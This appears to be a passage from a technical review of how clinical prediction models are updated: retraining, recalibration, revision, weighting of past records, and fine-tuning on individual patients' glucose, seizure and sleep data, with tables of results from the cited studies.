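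Switching to a different type of model can have a similar effect. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five models to records of 6,087 people with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Three of the models had an AUROC of 0.84, but they gave one patient risks of 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%, which fall on either side of the 2% threshold doctors commonly use for diagnosis.

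A developer who finds that an update has reversed 4% of correct pairs therefore needs to know what percentage an ordinary retraining would have reversed. Otherwise, the developer may blame a new input or method for changes that would have happened anyway.

### Whether some groups' predictions change more

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between social groups. They used glucose-sensor data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would include more than three episodes of severe high glucose, each lasting at least three hours. They divided the participants into six batches by date and retrained a logistic regression as each batch's data became available.

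A person's predictions counted as unstable if more than 20% of them switched between high and low risk from one version of the model to the next.

| Comparison | First group, unstable | Second group, unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Older and younger | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Lower and higher household income | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Female and male | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| Caregivers with less and more education | 5.1% | 4.4% |

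Bilionis and colleagues conclude that instability disproportionately affects already vulnerable groups. The evidence for this is weak. If half of the participants were female, the difference between the sexes would be two or three people. The differences by age and income are larger, but they could arise without unfairness in the model. A prediction switches most easily when a patient's predicted risk is close to the threshold, so a group with more borderline patients will have more switches. The models also predicted poorly, with average AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.65, and a switch may be a correction as easily as a new error.

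The same study offers some support for keeping old records. Retraining on all past data gave an average AUROC of 0.64–0.65, compared with 0.60–0.61 for retraining on the latest group alone. The researchers report that using only the latest group also widened the gaps between social groups in how many high-risk weeks the model detected. The study's averages show wider gaps for age, income and education, but not for sex.

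### Patients who lack the new data

Siddappa and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an update can harm an identifiable group. They studied updates that add a type of data only some patients have, in this case laboratory results. The first hospital's data covered 78,475 emergency department visits between 2020 and 2022. Three hours after each patient arrived, a model predicted whether the hospital would admit them. The old model used information from triage and monitoring, such as age, heart rate and blood pressure.

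The researchers updated this model in two ways, using the same patients' records. The first update retrained it with the old inputs. The second also added results from the 25 most common laboratory measurements and an indicator of whether a patient had any such results. The second update raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.802. About 83% of visits had laboratory results by the three-hour mark.

They then simulated a list of the 20% of visits with the highest scores, which staff might use to decide whom to see first. After ordinary retraining, the list included 18.8% of admitted patients without laboratory results, or 167 patients in a typical test set of 23,600 visits. After the update with laboratory data, it included 4.2%, or 38 patients. The updated list still included more admitted patients overall, 38.4% instead of 35.9%, because it gained about three with results for each one without results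 that it lost.

To check the finding, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses, then repeated the analysis on 100,000 emergency stays at a second hospital. The AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.805, and the share of admitted patients that the model identified rose from 37.8% to 40.6%. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, that share fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

The loss appeared with lists covering anywhere from 5% to 50% of visits, with both decision trees and linear models, and in every age, sex, race and insurance group the researchers examined. At the second hospital, Black patients had the largest relative fall, from 14.9% to 1.6%, and were also the least likely to have had a test by three hours.

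The loss was smaller when the researchers instead predicted intensive care admission or death. At the first hospital, a list of the top 5% caught 22.7% of the patients without laboratory results who had one of these outcomes, compared with 30.7% after ordinary retraining. That estimate is based on only about 24 such patients per test set, but the share caught also fell clearly at the second hospital, from 38.4% to 31.2% with a top-10% list.

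### Why untested patients fall down the list

Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Those with severe, life-threatening illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. A model can therefore use the absence of a test as a sign of lower risk.

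In Siddappa and colleagues' data, the update made predictions for untested patients more accurate on average. The hospital admitted 22.7% of them, while the ordinary retrained model predicted 33.9% and the updated model predicted 26.7%. But the update also raised scores for tested patients with abnormal results, so very few untested patients remained near the top of the ranking. About 86% of the patients on the updated list were eventually admitted, and a model rarely has enough information about an untested patient to predict a risk that high.

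To separate the causes, the researchers added the indicator and the laboratory values one at a time. Of the untested patients who were admitted, the model caught 18.8% before either addition, 9.6% with the indicator alone, and 11.6% with the values alone. Adding random numbers instead of the laboratory values had almost no effect. For intensive care or death, however, the values accounted for the whole loss and the indicator for almost none, so removing the indicator is not a reliable solution.

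The update also changed the order of untested patients among themselves, even though it had no new measurements for them. A linear model's score is:

score = (weights × old inputs) + (weight × test indicator) + (weights × laboratory values) + constant

For two untested patients, the indicator and laboratory terms are both zero and the constant is the same, so their order can change only if the weights on the old inputs change. The weight on age, for example, fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Older patients were more likely to have tests, so the laboratory data probably replaced part of age's contribution, which untested patients then lost. Ordinary retraining reversed 4.0% of the correctly ordered pairs of untested patients, while the update reversed 5.7%. The update also corrected more old errors, but the AUROC among untested patients still fell from 0.733 to 0.729. Decision trees, which can treat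 tested and untested patients separately, caused little of this extra reordering.

It is less certain that the lost alerts amount to harm. The ordinary retrained model put some untested patients on the list because it overestimated their risk. Its figures imply that about 60% of the untested patients it flagged were later admitted, compared with 80% of everyone it flagged. By that measure, the update moved alerts to patients who were more likely to need a bed. But an alert may be more useful for a patient whom staff have not fully assessed than for one whose abnormal results they have already seen. Siddappa and colleagues simulated the lists on past records, so they could count missed alerts but not measure their effects on patients. Admission is also partly a doctor's decision, and doctors may order tests because they already expect to admit someone.

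### Separate alert thresholds

The researchers tried several ways to prevent the loss. The table gives results for the admission model at the first hospital. The third column shows the share of correctly ordered pairs of untested patients that each version reversed.

| Version | AUROC | Untested pairs reversed | Untested admitted patients caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 0.767 | 4.0% | 18.8% |
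| Laboratory results added | 0.802 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| Added, trained with the compatibility loss | 0.785 | 1.2% | 13.5% |
| Added, but untested patients keep their old scores | 0.798 | 0% | 13.9% |
| Added, with separate thresholds | 0.802 | 5.7% | 18.7% |

Untested patients keep their old scores, so their order relative to one another does not change and compatibility among them is 1. They still lose alerts because tested patients move above them on the shared list. High compatibility within a group therefore does not keep the group from moving down a shared list.

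Separate thresholds for tested and untested patients address this. The hospital keeps the updated scores but ranks the two groups separately. Untested patients get the share of alerts they had after ordinary retraining, about 6%, and tested patients get the rest. This restored nearly all of the alerts that untested patients had lost, while the share of all admitted patients caught fell only from 38.4% to 38.1%. In a typical test set, it moved roughly 240 of 4,700 alerts and caught about 130 more untested patients who needed admission, but about 40 fewer admitted patients overall.

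At the second hospital, the policy caught 40.1% of all admitted patients and 22.4% of untested admitted patients, compared with 22.6% of the untested group after ordinary retraining. For intensive care or death, the policy recovered most of the loss. At the first hospital, the share of untested patients with those outcomes caught by the top-5% list had fallen from 30.7% to 22.7%, and the policy raised it to 27.8%.

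Someone still has to decide how many alerts each group should receive. Matching the previous share also preserves any unfairness in how the hospital distributed alerts before. Doubling the share for untested patients at the first hospital would have caught 32.2% of those who were admitted, while reducing the overall percentage caught only to 37.2%. A fixed share for untested patients also doesn't ensure that detection recovers equally for each group among them. Among Black patients at the first hospital, separate thresholds raised the percentage caught from 3.9% to 11.7%, but the model with ordinary retraining had caught 14.2%.

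## Should a drifting model be recalibrated, revised or retrained?

Retraining can reverse the order of two patients whom the old model ranked correctly, whereas recalibration keeps patients in the same order. Recalibration also needs far less data, since it estimates only one or two numbers. In several studies it corrected drift at least as well as retraining did. But it cannot help a model that has become worse at ranking patients, and it can make predictions less accurate for a group whose risk has not changed.

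### Four sizes of update

Updating methods differ in how much of the model they re-estimate. Their formulas are simplest in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up the effects of a patient's inputs. The log-odds of a probability p are logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

The smallest update changes only the intercept, which is the constant in the model:

logit(p new) = a + logit(p old)

Adding a constant, a, to every patient's log-odds multiplies their odds by the same factor, eᵃ. This is the right correction when an outcome has become more or less common for everyone. To find a, a developer fits a logistic regression to recent outcomes with the old model's log-odds as the only input and its coefficient fixed at 1, as *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes.

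Logistic recalibration also estimates a slope:

logit(p new) = a + b × logit(p old)

A slope below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. With a = 0 and b = 0.71, for example, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 83% and a risk of 10% becomes 17%. As long as b is positive, a single recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, so the AUROC is unchanged.

Revision, or refitting, re-estimates the coefficient of each input. It can therefore account for a change in how an input relates to the outcome, and it can change the ranking of patients by predicted risk. Rebuilding, the largest update, produces a new model, which may have different inputs or use a different algorithm. Revision and rebuilding are both forms of retraining.

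*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* applied the three smaller updates to a model that predicts whether a couple will have a baby over several cycles of IVF. The table shows some of the coefficients. ICSI is a form of IVF in which a single sperm is injected into the egg.

| Term | Original | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
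| Second cycle rather than first | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| ICSI rather than ordinary IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

Logistic recalibration shrinks every coefficient except the intercept by about a quarter, while revision changes each one separately. The original model gave couples using ICSI 24% higher odds of a live birth, and revision removes this difference almost entirely. Recalibration could not have done this without nearly removing the effects of the other predictors too, because it multiplies all their coefficients by the same number.

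Larger updates often bring smaller gains. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* measured these gains with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risks and actual outcomes, where lower is better. On more recent patients, the original model scored 0.172. Updating the intercept lowered the score to 0.165, logistic recalibration to 0.158 and refitting to 0.157. Adding a new input, the hormone progesterone, lowered it to 0.150.

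### How recalibration can mislead a subgroup

Suppose that patients with a predicted risk of 10% now have the outcome only 6% of the time. The new intercept is:

a = logit(0.06) − logit(0.10) = −2.75 + 2.20 = −0.55

This multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.57. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.144, which lowers the predicted risk to 12.6%.

Now suppose the outcome is death and the whole improvement comes from a new treatment for heart failure, as in the earlier example. The table covers 1,000 patients whose risk the old model estimated at 10%.

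| Group | Patients | Deaths now | Old prediction | After recalibration | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 800 | 40 (5%) | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Pneumonia | 200 | 20 (10%) | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The old model was right about the pneumonia patients, but the recalibrated one predicts 12 deaths among them when 20 will occur. A pneumonia patient whose risk is still 20% now has a predicted risk of 12.6%, so a hospital with an alert threshold of 15% would no longer receive an alert for that patient. This error doesn't show in the overall figures, where 60 deaths are predicted and 60 observed.

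Revision corrects both groups by lowering the coefficient for heart failure by 0.75 and leaving the intercept unchanged. This requires an input that identifies patients with heart failure, and enough deaths to estimate its new effect. Recalibrating each group separately would also work, but it would change how patients in one group rank against patients in the other.

If deaths fell because staff acted on the model's alerts, recalibration would also cause the feedback problem described earlier.

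Recalibration can also benefit groups unequally. Davis and colleagues repeatedly recalibrated their models of complications after veterans' operations, 91% of which were on men. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the calibration gap between them. Recalibration helped men more, so in later years the gap was wider than it was with the original model. Women were no worse off, but a correction fitted to all patients mostly reflects the largest group.

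### Recalibration compared with refitting

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested the methods on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They trained it on 2,853 American patients from 2007–2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. The death rate had fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%. The table compares updates based on the latest quarter with updates based on the latest eight quarters. The ideal calibration slope is 1.

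| Quarterly update | Brier score, 1 quarter | Slope, 1 quarter | Brier score, 8 quarters | Slope, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Intercept only | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.92 |
| Refitting | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.76 |

Refitting on a single quarter was no better than leaving the model unchanged. Each quarter had about 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 parameters. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine that the model used as an input, so those quarters contained no information about its effect. With eight quarters of data, refitting matched recalibration's Brier score but never beat it. The model ranked patients poorly throughout, with an AUROC of about 0.6, and these results may not apply to models with stronger inputs.

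Drift was faster during the coronavirus pandemic. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) trained models on patients admitted to Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, in the first weeks of the pandemic. They then followed 25,677 later patients until April 2022. Survival to 28 days rose from 77% to 89%. After every 500 new patients, the system checked calibration in the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points.

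| Update | AUROC, regression | Calibration gap, regression | AUROC, decision trees | Calibration gap, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 11.9 points | 0.762 | 10.9 points |
| Intercept only | 0.753 | 2.1 | 0.759 | 1.5 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.755 | 1.6 | 0.759 | 1.6 |
| Refitting, same inputs | 0.749 | 1.4 | 0.749 | 1.5 |
| Refitting, inputs chosen again | 0.758 | 1.9 | 0.736 | 1.7 |

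Changing one number removed more than four-fifths of the calibration error. Refitted models were barely better calibrated than that, and refitting reduced the AUROC of the decision trees by up to 0.026. Recalibration also lowers the AUROC slightly, because the AUROC pools patients from periods with different corrections. Models that were not updated had negative net benefit at many thresholds, meaning that a hospital would have made better decisions without using them.

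Refitting is riskiest when outcomes are scarce. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* reports that refitting on 250 respondents, of whom typically only 19 to 27 had attempted suicide, lowered the AUROC by about 0.04.

### Choosing the smallest adequate update

A developer rarely knows which kind of drift has occurred. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test that compares the available updates and recommends a simple one unless a more complex one is clearly more accurate. The test accounts for the uncertainty in small samples and works with any type of model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome.

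In simulations, the test usually recommended:

- no update when nothing had changed
- no update or a modest recalibration when only the mix of patients had changed
- a new intercept when the outcome rate had changed
- refitting when the relation between inputs and outcome had changed.

These updates were calibrated at least as well as more complex ones. In real data on veterans' admissions, however, small samples sometimes led the test to select a simpler update than later results justified.

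An older method, the closed testing procedure, can make the opposite mistake when it has too little data. In the lung transplant study it updated the model in only 12 of the 24 quarters, but selected refitting five times based on a single quarter's data, and the resulting slope was 0.12. With two quarters of data it never selected refitting, and the slope was 0.77.

Choosing updates this way can also work better than retraining on a schedule. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a national model of kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation. Over six years, a version that developers retrained once and recalibrated twice, guided by monitoring and the 2019 test, outperformed one rebuilt every year from the previous year's data.

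### When a model needs retraining

The clearest reason to retrain is a fall in discrimination that a change in the mix of patients cannot explain. Recalibrating the Boston sepsis model after its AUROC fell to 0.525 would have given almost every patient a predicted risk close to the average. Those predictions would have been well calibrated but useless for telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The model needed inputs based on the new diagnosis codes.

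Changes in individual risk factors are weaker evidence that a new model is needed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes "level drift", which a new baseline risk can correct, from "structural drift", which requires new coefficients. The Polish intensive care model described earlier showed only level drift, even though many associations had changed. A developer who finds changed associations should therefore test whether recalibration is enough before building a new model.

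Elayan and colleagues simulated what happens when associations do change. They generated an older population and a target population with known differences, and drew a quarter of the training records from the target. When the patient mix, the outcome rate and the effects of some inputs all differed, updating only the intercept gave a typical calibration slope of about 0.75. Logistic recalibration raised it to 0.95 or higher, although the result varied widely between samples. A model trained on the target patients alone had a slope of 0.73 and the lowest AUROC of all.

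That last model was trained on too few patients to benefit from being up to date. When the two populations were identical, adding the other records raised the AUROC by 0.03–0.04 with the smallest samples, but by less than 0.01 once the target sample met the recommended minimum for building a model. Full retraining on new patients is therefore most reasonable when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed substantially and the hospital has recorded enough new outcomes to estimate the new one.

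High patient volumes make frequent retraining practical. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that, in the children's emergency department described earlier, weekly retraining gave a Brier score of 0.113, compared with 0.123 for the unchanged model. It also moved the calibration intercept from 0.32 to 0.03, where 0 is ideal. Recalibration might have achieved much of the improvement in the intercept, but it could not have reversed the unchanged model's fall in AUROC.

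### How many past records to use

A sliding window uses only the most recent records for each update. A short window reflects current care but contains few outcomes. Lengthening it adds outcomes but also brings in patients treated under older conditions.

In the lung transplant data, an intercept estimated from one quarter, with about 60 deaths, has a typical chance error of about 0.14. Using eight quarters reduces this to 0.05 but makes the estimate more out of date. The log-odds of death fell by about 0.08 a year between the training period and the later years. Records in a two-year window are a year old on average, so the window lags behind the true level by about 0.08, compared with 0.01 for a single quarter. The longer window is still more accurate overall as long as the change is gradual. After a sudden change it is much less accurate, because three months later seven-eighths of its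 records still come from the old conditions.

Waiting for outcomes also delays updating. A hospital has to wait a year to learn which patients survived that long, so even its newest usable records are a year old. Schnellinger and colleagues ignored this delay in their simulation. Levy and colleagues, who waited 28 days before using each patient's outcome, found that ignoring the delay made updating look more successful than it was.

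A model can also give older records gradually less weight. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, in *Comparing Predictive Performance of Time Invariant and Time Variant Clinical Prediction Models*, updated a model of death after heart surgery with every new patient at a Manchester hospital. Each update multiplied the weight of all earlier records by 0.9997, so a record kept about 41% of its weight after 3,000 more patients and 5% after 10,000. The model's AUROC rose from 0.72 in 2012 to 0.84 in 2018, while the alternatives had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.75 in 2017 and 2018. But a model recalibrated yearly was almost as well calibrated and did not need a continuous supply of data. At Northwell, a similar method did not outperform recalibration.

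Jenkins and colleagues also tried to anticipate drift by extending the 2009–2011 trend in death rates into the future. The resulting model was the least accurate of their four, and its predicted odds of death were about twice as high as they should have been.

### Combining old and new models

A developer can combine the predictions of an old model and a new one instead of choosing one training window. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, did this for acute kidney injury with records of 141,696 patients at the University of Kansas Medical Center. They trained decision trees on patients from 2010–2011 and adapted them with data from a later year. They trained a second set of trees on the later year alone. They then fitted a logistic regression to the later year's outcomes to set the weight given to each model.

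With only a quarter of the later year's training data, the combination predicted any kidney injury better than either model alone. Its average AUROC was 0.03 higher than the new model's and 0.02 higher than the unchanged old model's. The combination was also the most accurate with all the data, but the size of that gain is unclear because the published averages don't match the reported ranking of the other two models.

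The comparison omits evidence a hospital would need. Zhang and colleagues tested each combination on other patients from the same year, whereas a hospital would use it on the following year's patients. They did not report calibration or compare their method with recalibration. They also did not test the combined model on the 2010–2011 patients, so it may not have remained accurate for patients like them, even though it keeps the old trees.

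ADAPT is a method that prepares a model for drift before it happens. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, describe three steps:

1. Fit a separate regression to each past year and to the current year.
2. Form weighted mixtures of their coefficients to represent possible futures, and discard any that predict poorly for a held-out group of current patients.
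3. Choose the coefficients that give the smallest error in the worst of the remaining futures.

Only the coefficients from past years are needed, so a hospital doesn't have to keep or share the old records.

The researchers used ADAPT to predict suicide attempts within a year among patients with mental health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham in Boston. They trained models for successive years and tested them all on patients from 2020. ADAPT's average AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.846 for models trained on all records up to the same year and 0.829 for models trained on that year alone. At Duke University's hospitals, the averages were 0.800, 0.771 and 0.758, respectively.

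ADAPT's performance also declined more slowly. The researchers measured how much of its AUROC above 0.5 each model lost compared with a model trained in the test year. After eight years, ADAPT had lost 7.7% on average, models trained on all earlier records had lost 12.1%, and models trained on a single year had lost more than 17%.

These results concern only discrimination. The training data included 20 patients without a suicide attempt for every patient with one, which makes attempts look far more common than they are. The model would therefore still need recalibration before a clinician could use its output as an estimate of risk.

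ADAPT also assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of past years. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a new pandemic could break this assumption. A change in diagnosis codes could break it too, but the researchers had grouped the old and new codes into shared categories. Without those categories, no mixture of the earlier models would have contained a coefficient for the new codes.

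## Does fine-tuning on a patient's own data restore accuracy?

The updates described so far change one model for everyone. Fine-tuning on a single patient's data is possible when the model predicts a repeating signal, such as glucose or brain activity. It might repair forgetting by adapting a retrained model back to a patient for whom it has become inaccurate.

Several studies support the claim that a model fine-tuned on a patient's own data predicts better for that patient than the population model does, although the gains vary widely and some patients' predictions get worse. There is only indirect evidence that fine-tuning also restores the accuracy a patient lost when the developer retrained the population model on a newer cohort. To test this directly, researchers would have to retrain a model, measure the loss for earlier patients, fine-tune the retrained model for each of them and measure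 again. No published study appears to have done all of this.

### Combining a patient's data with everyone else's

Fine-tuning helps when patients differ from one another and there is enough data to estimate those differences. Suppose a model estimates one number for each patient, such as their usual glucose level. The true values vary between patients with a variance of 1, and each measurement adds random error with a variance of 4. A population model that predicts the average for everyone has an expected squared error of 1. Using the average of two measurements from the patient instead doubles the expected squared error to 4/2 = 2.

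A weighted combination does better than either. If w is the weight on the patient's own measurements:

expected squared error = w² × 2 + (1 − w)² × 1

This is lowest when w is 1/3, which gives 2/9 + 4/9 = 2/3.

Fine-tuning works in roughly the same way. Training starts from the population model's parameters and moves towards the values that best fit the patient's data, so stopping early gives a mixture of the two. If training continues until the model fits only the two measurements, the error is 2, which is larger than the unmodified model's error.

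If retraining on newer patients moves the population value 1 unit away from the earlier patients' average, then by the same arithmetic the expected squared error for an earlier patient rises from 1 to 2. The table shows how much fine-tuning on the patient's own measurements might reduce that error, using the best weight in each case.

| Measurements from the patient | Used alone | Combined with the original model | Combined with the retrained model |
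|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With two measurements from the patient, fine-tuning the retrained model brings the error back to 1, where it was before retraining. But fine-tuning the original model would have reduced it to 0.67, so retraining still leaves the patient with less accurate predictions. With 16 measurements, fine-tuning either model gives nearly the same error. It is therefore most plausible that fine-tuning restores accuracy for patients with many measurements.

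Real measurements usually contain less information than you would expect from their number. Consecutive glucose readings are nearly identical, and a day of them may cover only three meals.

*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) found a similar pattern when a hospital's ultrasound model was fine-tuned for a new device, a cheap handheld probe, instead of a new patient. Fine-tuning on two images made the model's measurements significantly worse. From four images upwards, the error fell by about 0.75 mm each time the number of images doubled, but that trend alone does not show that the fine-tuned model was more accurate than the original.

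### Which parts of a model to adapt

The smallest change is a personal offset or threshold. If glucose forecasts for one person average 10 mg/dL too high, the software can subtract 10. If a seizure detector gives one patient too many false alarms, a clinician can raise that patient's threshold. Either change requires estimating only one number. However, it cannot improve how well the model ranks that person's hours by risk, just as recalibration cannot improve the ranking of patients in a population.

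A larger change is to retrain the last layer of a neural network, which makes a prediction from the features that earlier layers extract from the signal. This can change how much each feature counts for a patient, but it cannot create new features. Retraining every layer can create them, but it requires estimating far more parameters. *Personalizing deep learning models for automatic sleep staging* (Mikkelsen and de Vos, 2018) adapts a network that classifies sleep stages to individuals. The network has about 16.6 million parameters, of which 2,505 are in the last layer.

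Whether fine-tuning works at all can depend on which layers are retrained. In *Applicability of memorization indicators for early spotting of overfitting*, Lehmler, Glasmachers and Iossifidis (2026) trained a network to recognise 49 hand and arm movements from the electrical activity of muscles, a method that could help to control a prosthesis or exoskeleton. They trained it on 20 healthy people, then fine-tuned it separately for each of ten others. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy for the new users was 6.5%, compared with about 2% for guessing. Retraining the last two layers raised this to about 34% on unseen repetitions of the movements, which matched its accuracy for the original 20 people.

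Retraining all the layers on the same data failed. The network could not recognise new repetitions from the same user, and it also fitted the training repetitions poorly, so overfitting (learning the peculiarities of the training data) cannot fully explain the failure. Lehmler and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods, and these may not have suited retraining the whole network. Collecting four repetitions of each movement instead of one made little difference.

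*Personalized Spiking Neural Networks with Ferroelectric Synapses for EEG Signal Processing* (2026) also chose the last two layers, in a model of brain signals from electroencephalography (EEG). However, the researchers made that choice by comparing accuracy on test data, which can make it look better than it would on new recordings.

Mikkelsen and de Vos, by contrast, successfully retrained their whole sleep network, and some of the largest changes were in its early layers. They attribute this to slight differences between people in the frequency bands that the network detects. The best layers to retrain therefore depend on how the signal differs between people, and a developer has to find them by testing.

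### Glucose forecasts

Glucose forecasts are among the easiest predictions to personalise because the sensor supplies the labels.

Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, measured how much personal data such a model needs. They trained a separate network for each of 25 people with type 1 diabetes and tested it on the last fifth of that person's record. The training data ranged from one day to everything recorded before the test period, typically 22 days. The table shows the typical error in mg/dL.

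| Personal data used | 30 minutes ahead | 60 minutes ahead | 120 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 27.17 | 34.37 | 42.41 |
| 3 days | 20.61 | 29.69 | 36.59 |
| 6 days | 19.12 | 28.03 | 32.90 |
| 10 days | 19.05 | 27.40 | 35.96 |
| 15 days | 18.29 | 25.84 | 33.13 |
| Full record | 16.24 | 25.00 | 30.20 |

For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, the first three days of data produced 60% of the total improvement. But the shorter periods all came from the start of the record, so the one-day model's training data was about three weeks old when its test began. Changes in the person since then may explain some of its extra error. The researchers also used separate data to choose which version of each full-record model to keep, which gave those models an advantage in training.

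Each model in the study learned from one person's data, so the results cannot establish that a personal model is better than a population model. They do show that a small personal model can be fairly accurate. A set of physiological equations with only four parameters per person had an error of 18.89 mg/dL at 30 minutes when fitted to the longer record.

*Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (Escorihuela-Altaba, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger group of 192 adults with automated insulin pumps. Each person's digital twin was a simulation of how their body processes sugar and insulin. The researchers fitted the simulation to seven days of each person's data and tested it on the next three. They report that fitting only the most influential of its 15 parameters reduced the error on the test days by 60%. This figure concerns which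 parameters to fit, and does not by itself establish an advantage over a shared model trained on many people's data.

In *Deep Learning-Based Hypoglycemia Classification Across Multiple Prediction Horizons*, Cinar, Onwuchekwa and Maleshkova (2025) compared personal and population models using about eight weeks of data from each of 12 people with type 1 diabetes. For each person, they trained a network on the other 11, fine-tuned a copy on half of that person's data, and tested both versions on the same later portion. The network estimated how soon the person's glucose would fall to 70 mg/dL or below, choosing from nine categories.

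Fine-tuning on a patient's own data had mixed results. It raised the share of readings correctly identified as 5–15 minutes before low glucose from 68% to 72%, but it worsened predictions 12–24 hours ahead, lowering their F1 score from 0.38 to 0.31. F1 combines sensitivity and precision into one number, where 1 is perfect. Averaged over all nine categories, F1 fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.32.

Individual results in the 5–15 minute category also varied widely around the average. F1 rose for six people, stayed the same for one and fell for five, although three of those falls were only 0.01. One person's sensitivity rose from 53% to 78%, which accounts for more than half of the average gain. Another's fell from 60% to 56%, but that person had only about 25 such readings in the test data, so the fall may represent a single reading. Numbers this small make it hard to tell who benefited.

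In *Impact of Age Specialized Models for Hypoglycemia Classification* (2026), fine-tuning models to individuals lowered performance on average. The study compared a model trained on all ages with models for four age groups, testing them on ten new people from each group.

### Seizure forecasting and detection

Labels are much harder to get for seizures because they are rare and an expert has to mark them in the EEG recording. *Calibrating Deep Learning Classifiers for Patient-Independent Electroencephalogram Seizure Forecasting* (2024) examined whether one or two labelled seizures are enough. The researchers trained a network on other patients to distinguish the 15 minutes before a seizure from normal brain activity, then fine-tuned it on one or two of a new patient's seizures and tested it on the rest of that patient's data.

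Researchers tested fine-tuning on a patient's own data with eight patients in each of two datasets. Fine-tuning on one labelled seizure raised average accuracy by 12% in the first dataset and 15% in the second, while using two seizures raised it by 16% and 23%. Accuracy improved for all 16 patients.

The population model was a weak baseline, however. Fine-tuning on two labelled seizures raised the AUROC by about 0.40 in the first dataset and 0.43 in the second. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the population model's was at most about 0.60 in the first and 0.57 in the second.

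The researchers also rescaled the signal differently for the two models. They used averages from the training patients for the population model, but from the patient's own labelled recording for the fine-tuned one. Some of the gain may have come from this simpler adjustment. They selected equal amounts of normal and pre-seizure recording, but the 15 minutes before a seizure are rare in daily life, so a much larger share of alarms would be false than in the study.

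*Personalization on a Budget* (Shahbazinia, Dan and colleagues, 2025) studies a related task, detecting seizures as they happen. Its system, EpiSMART, starts with a network trained on other patients and fine-tunes it on the first labelled hour of a child's recording. It then collects four-second segments that the network classifies as seizures or classifies with low confidence. Each time it has collected 15, an expert labels them and the system trains the network again, also replaying data from a store of up to an hour of that child's past data.

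The researchers tested several methods on recordings of 24 children with epilepsy.

| Method | F1 score (out of 100) | False alarms per day | Labelling per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model, never updated | 48 | 7.07 | None |
| Hourly updates | 71 | 5.18 | The whole recording |
| EpiSMART | 70 | 1.65 | 6.5 minutes |
| Updates on randomly chosen segments | 49 | 20.83 | 6.6 minutes |

EpiSMART nearly matched the F1 score of hourly updates with far fewer labels. But updating on a similar number of randomly chosen segments produced almost three times as many false alarms as the original model. Only about three of the 982 hours of recording contained seizures, so random segments rarely included one, and they gradually replaced more useful stored examples. Fine-tuning on a patient's own data can therefore make a model worse even when every label is correct.

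These results would be hard to reproduce at home, partly because an expert would have to label new segments about six times a day. The researchers also arranged each recording to begin with a seizure, whereas a real patient would have to wait for one. If the network misses a seizure with high confidence, the system doesn't send the segment to the expert, so it may keep making the same mistake. Shahbazinia and colleagues report averages, which don't show whether detection got worse for any of the children.

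### Sleep, daily activity and movement

Mikkelsen and de Vos studied sleep staging using two nights of recordings from each of 19 people. They fine-tuned a general network on each person's first night and tested it on the second. Accuracy rose by only about two percentage points on average, and typical accuracy fell for four of the 19 people.

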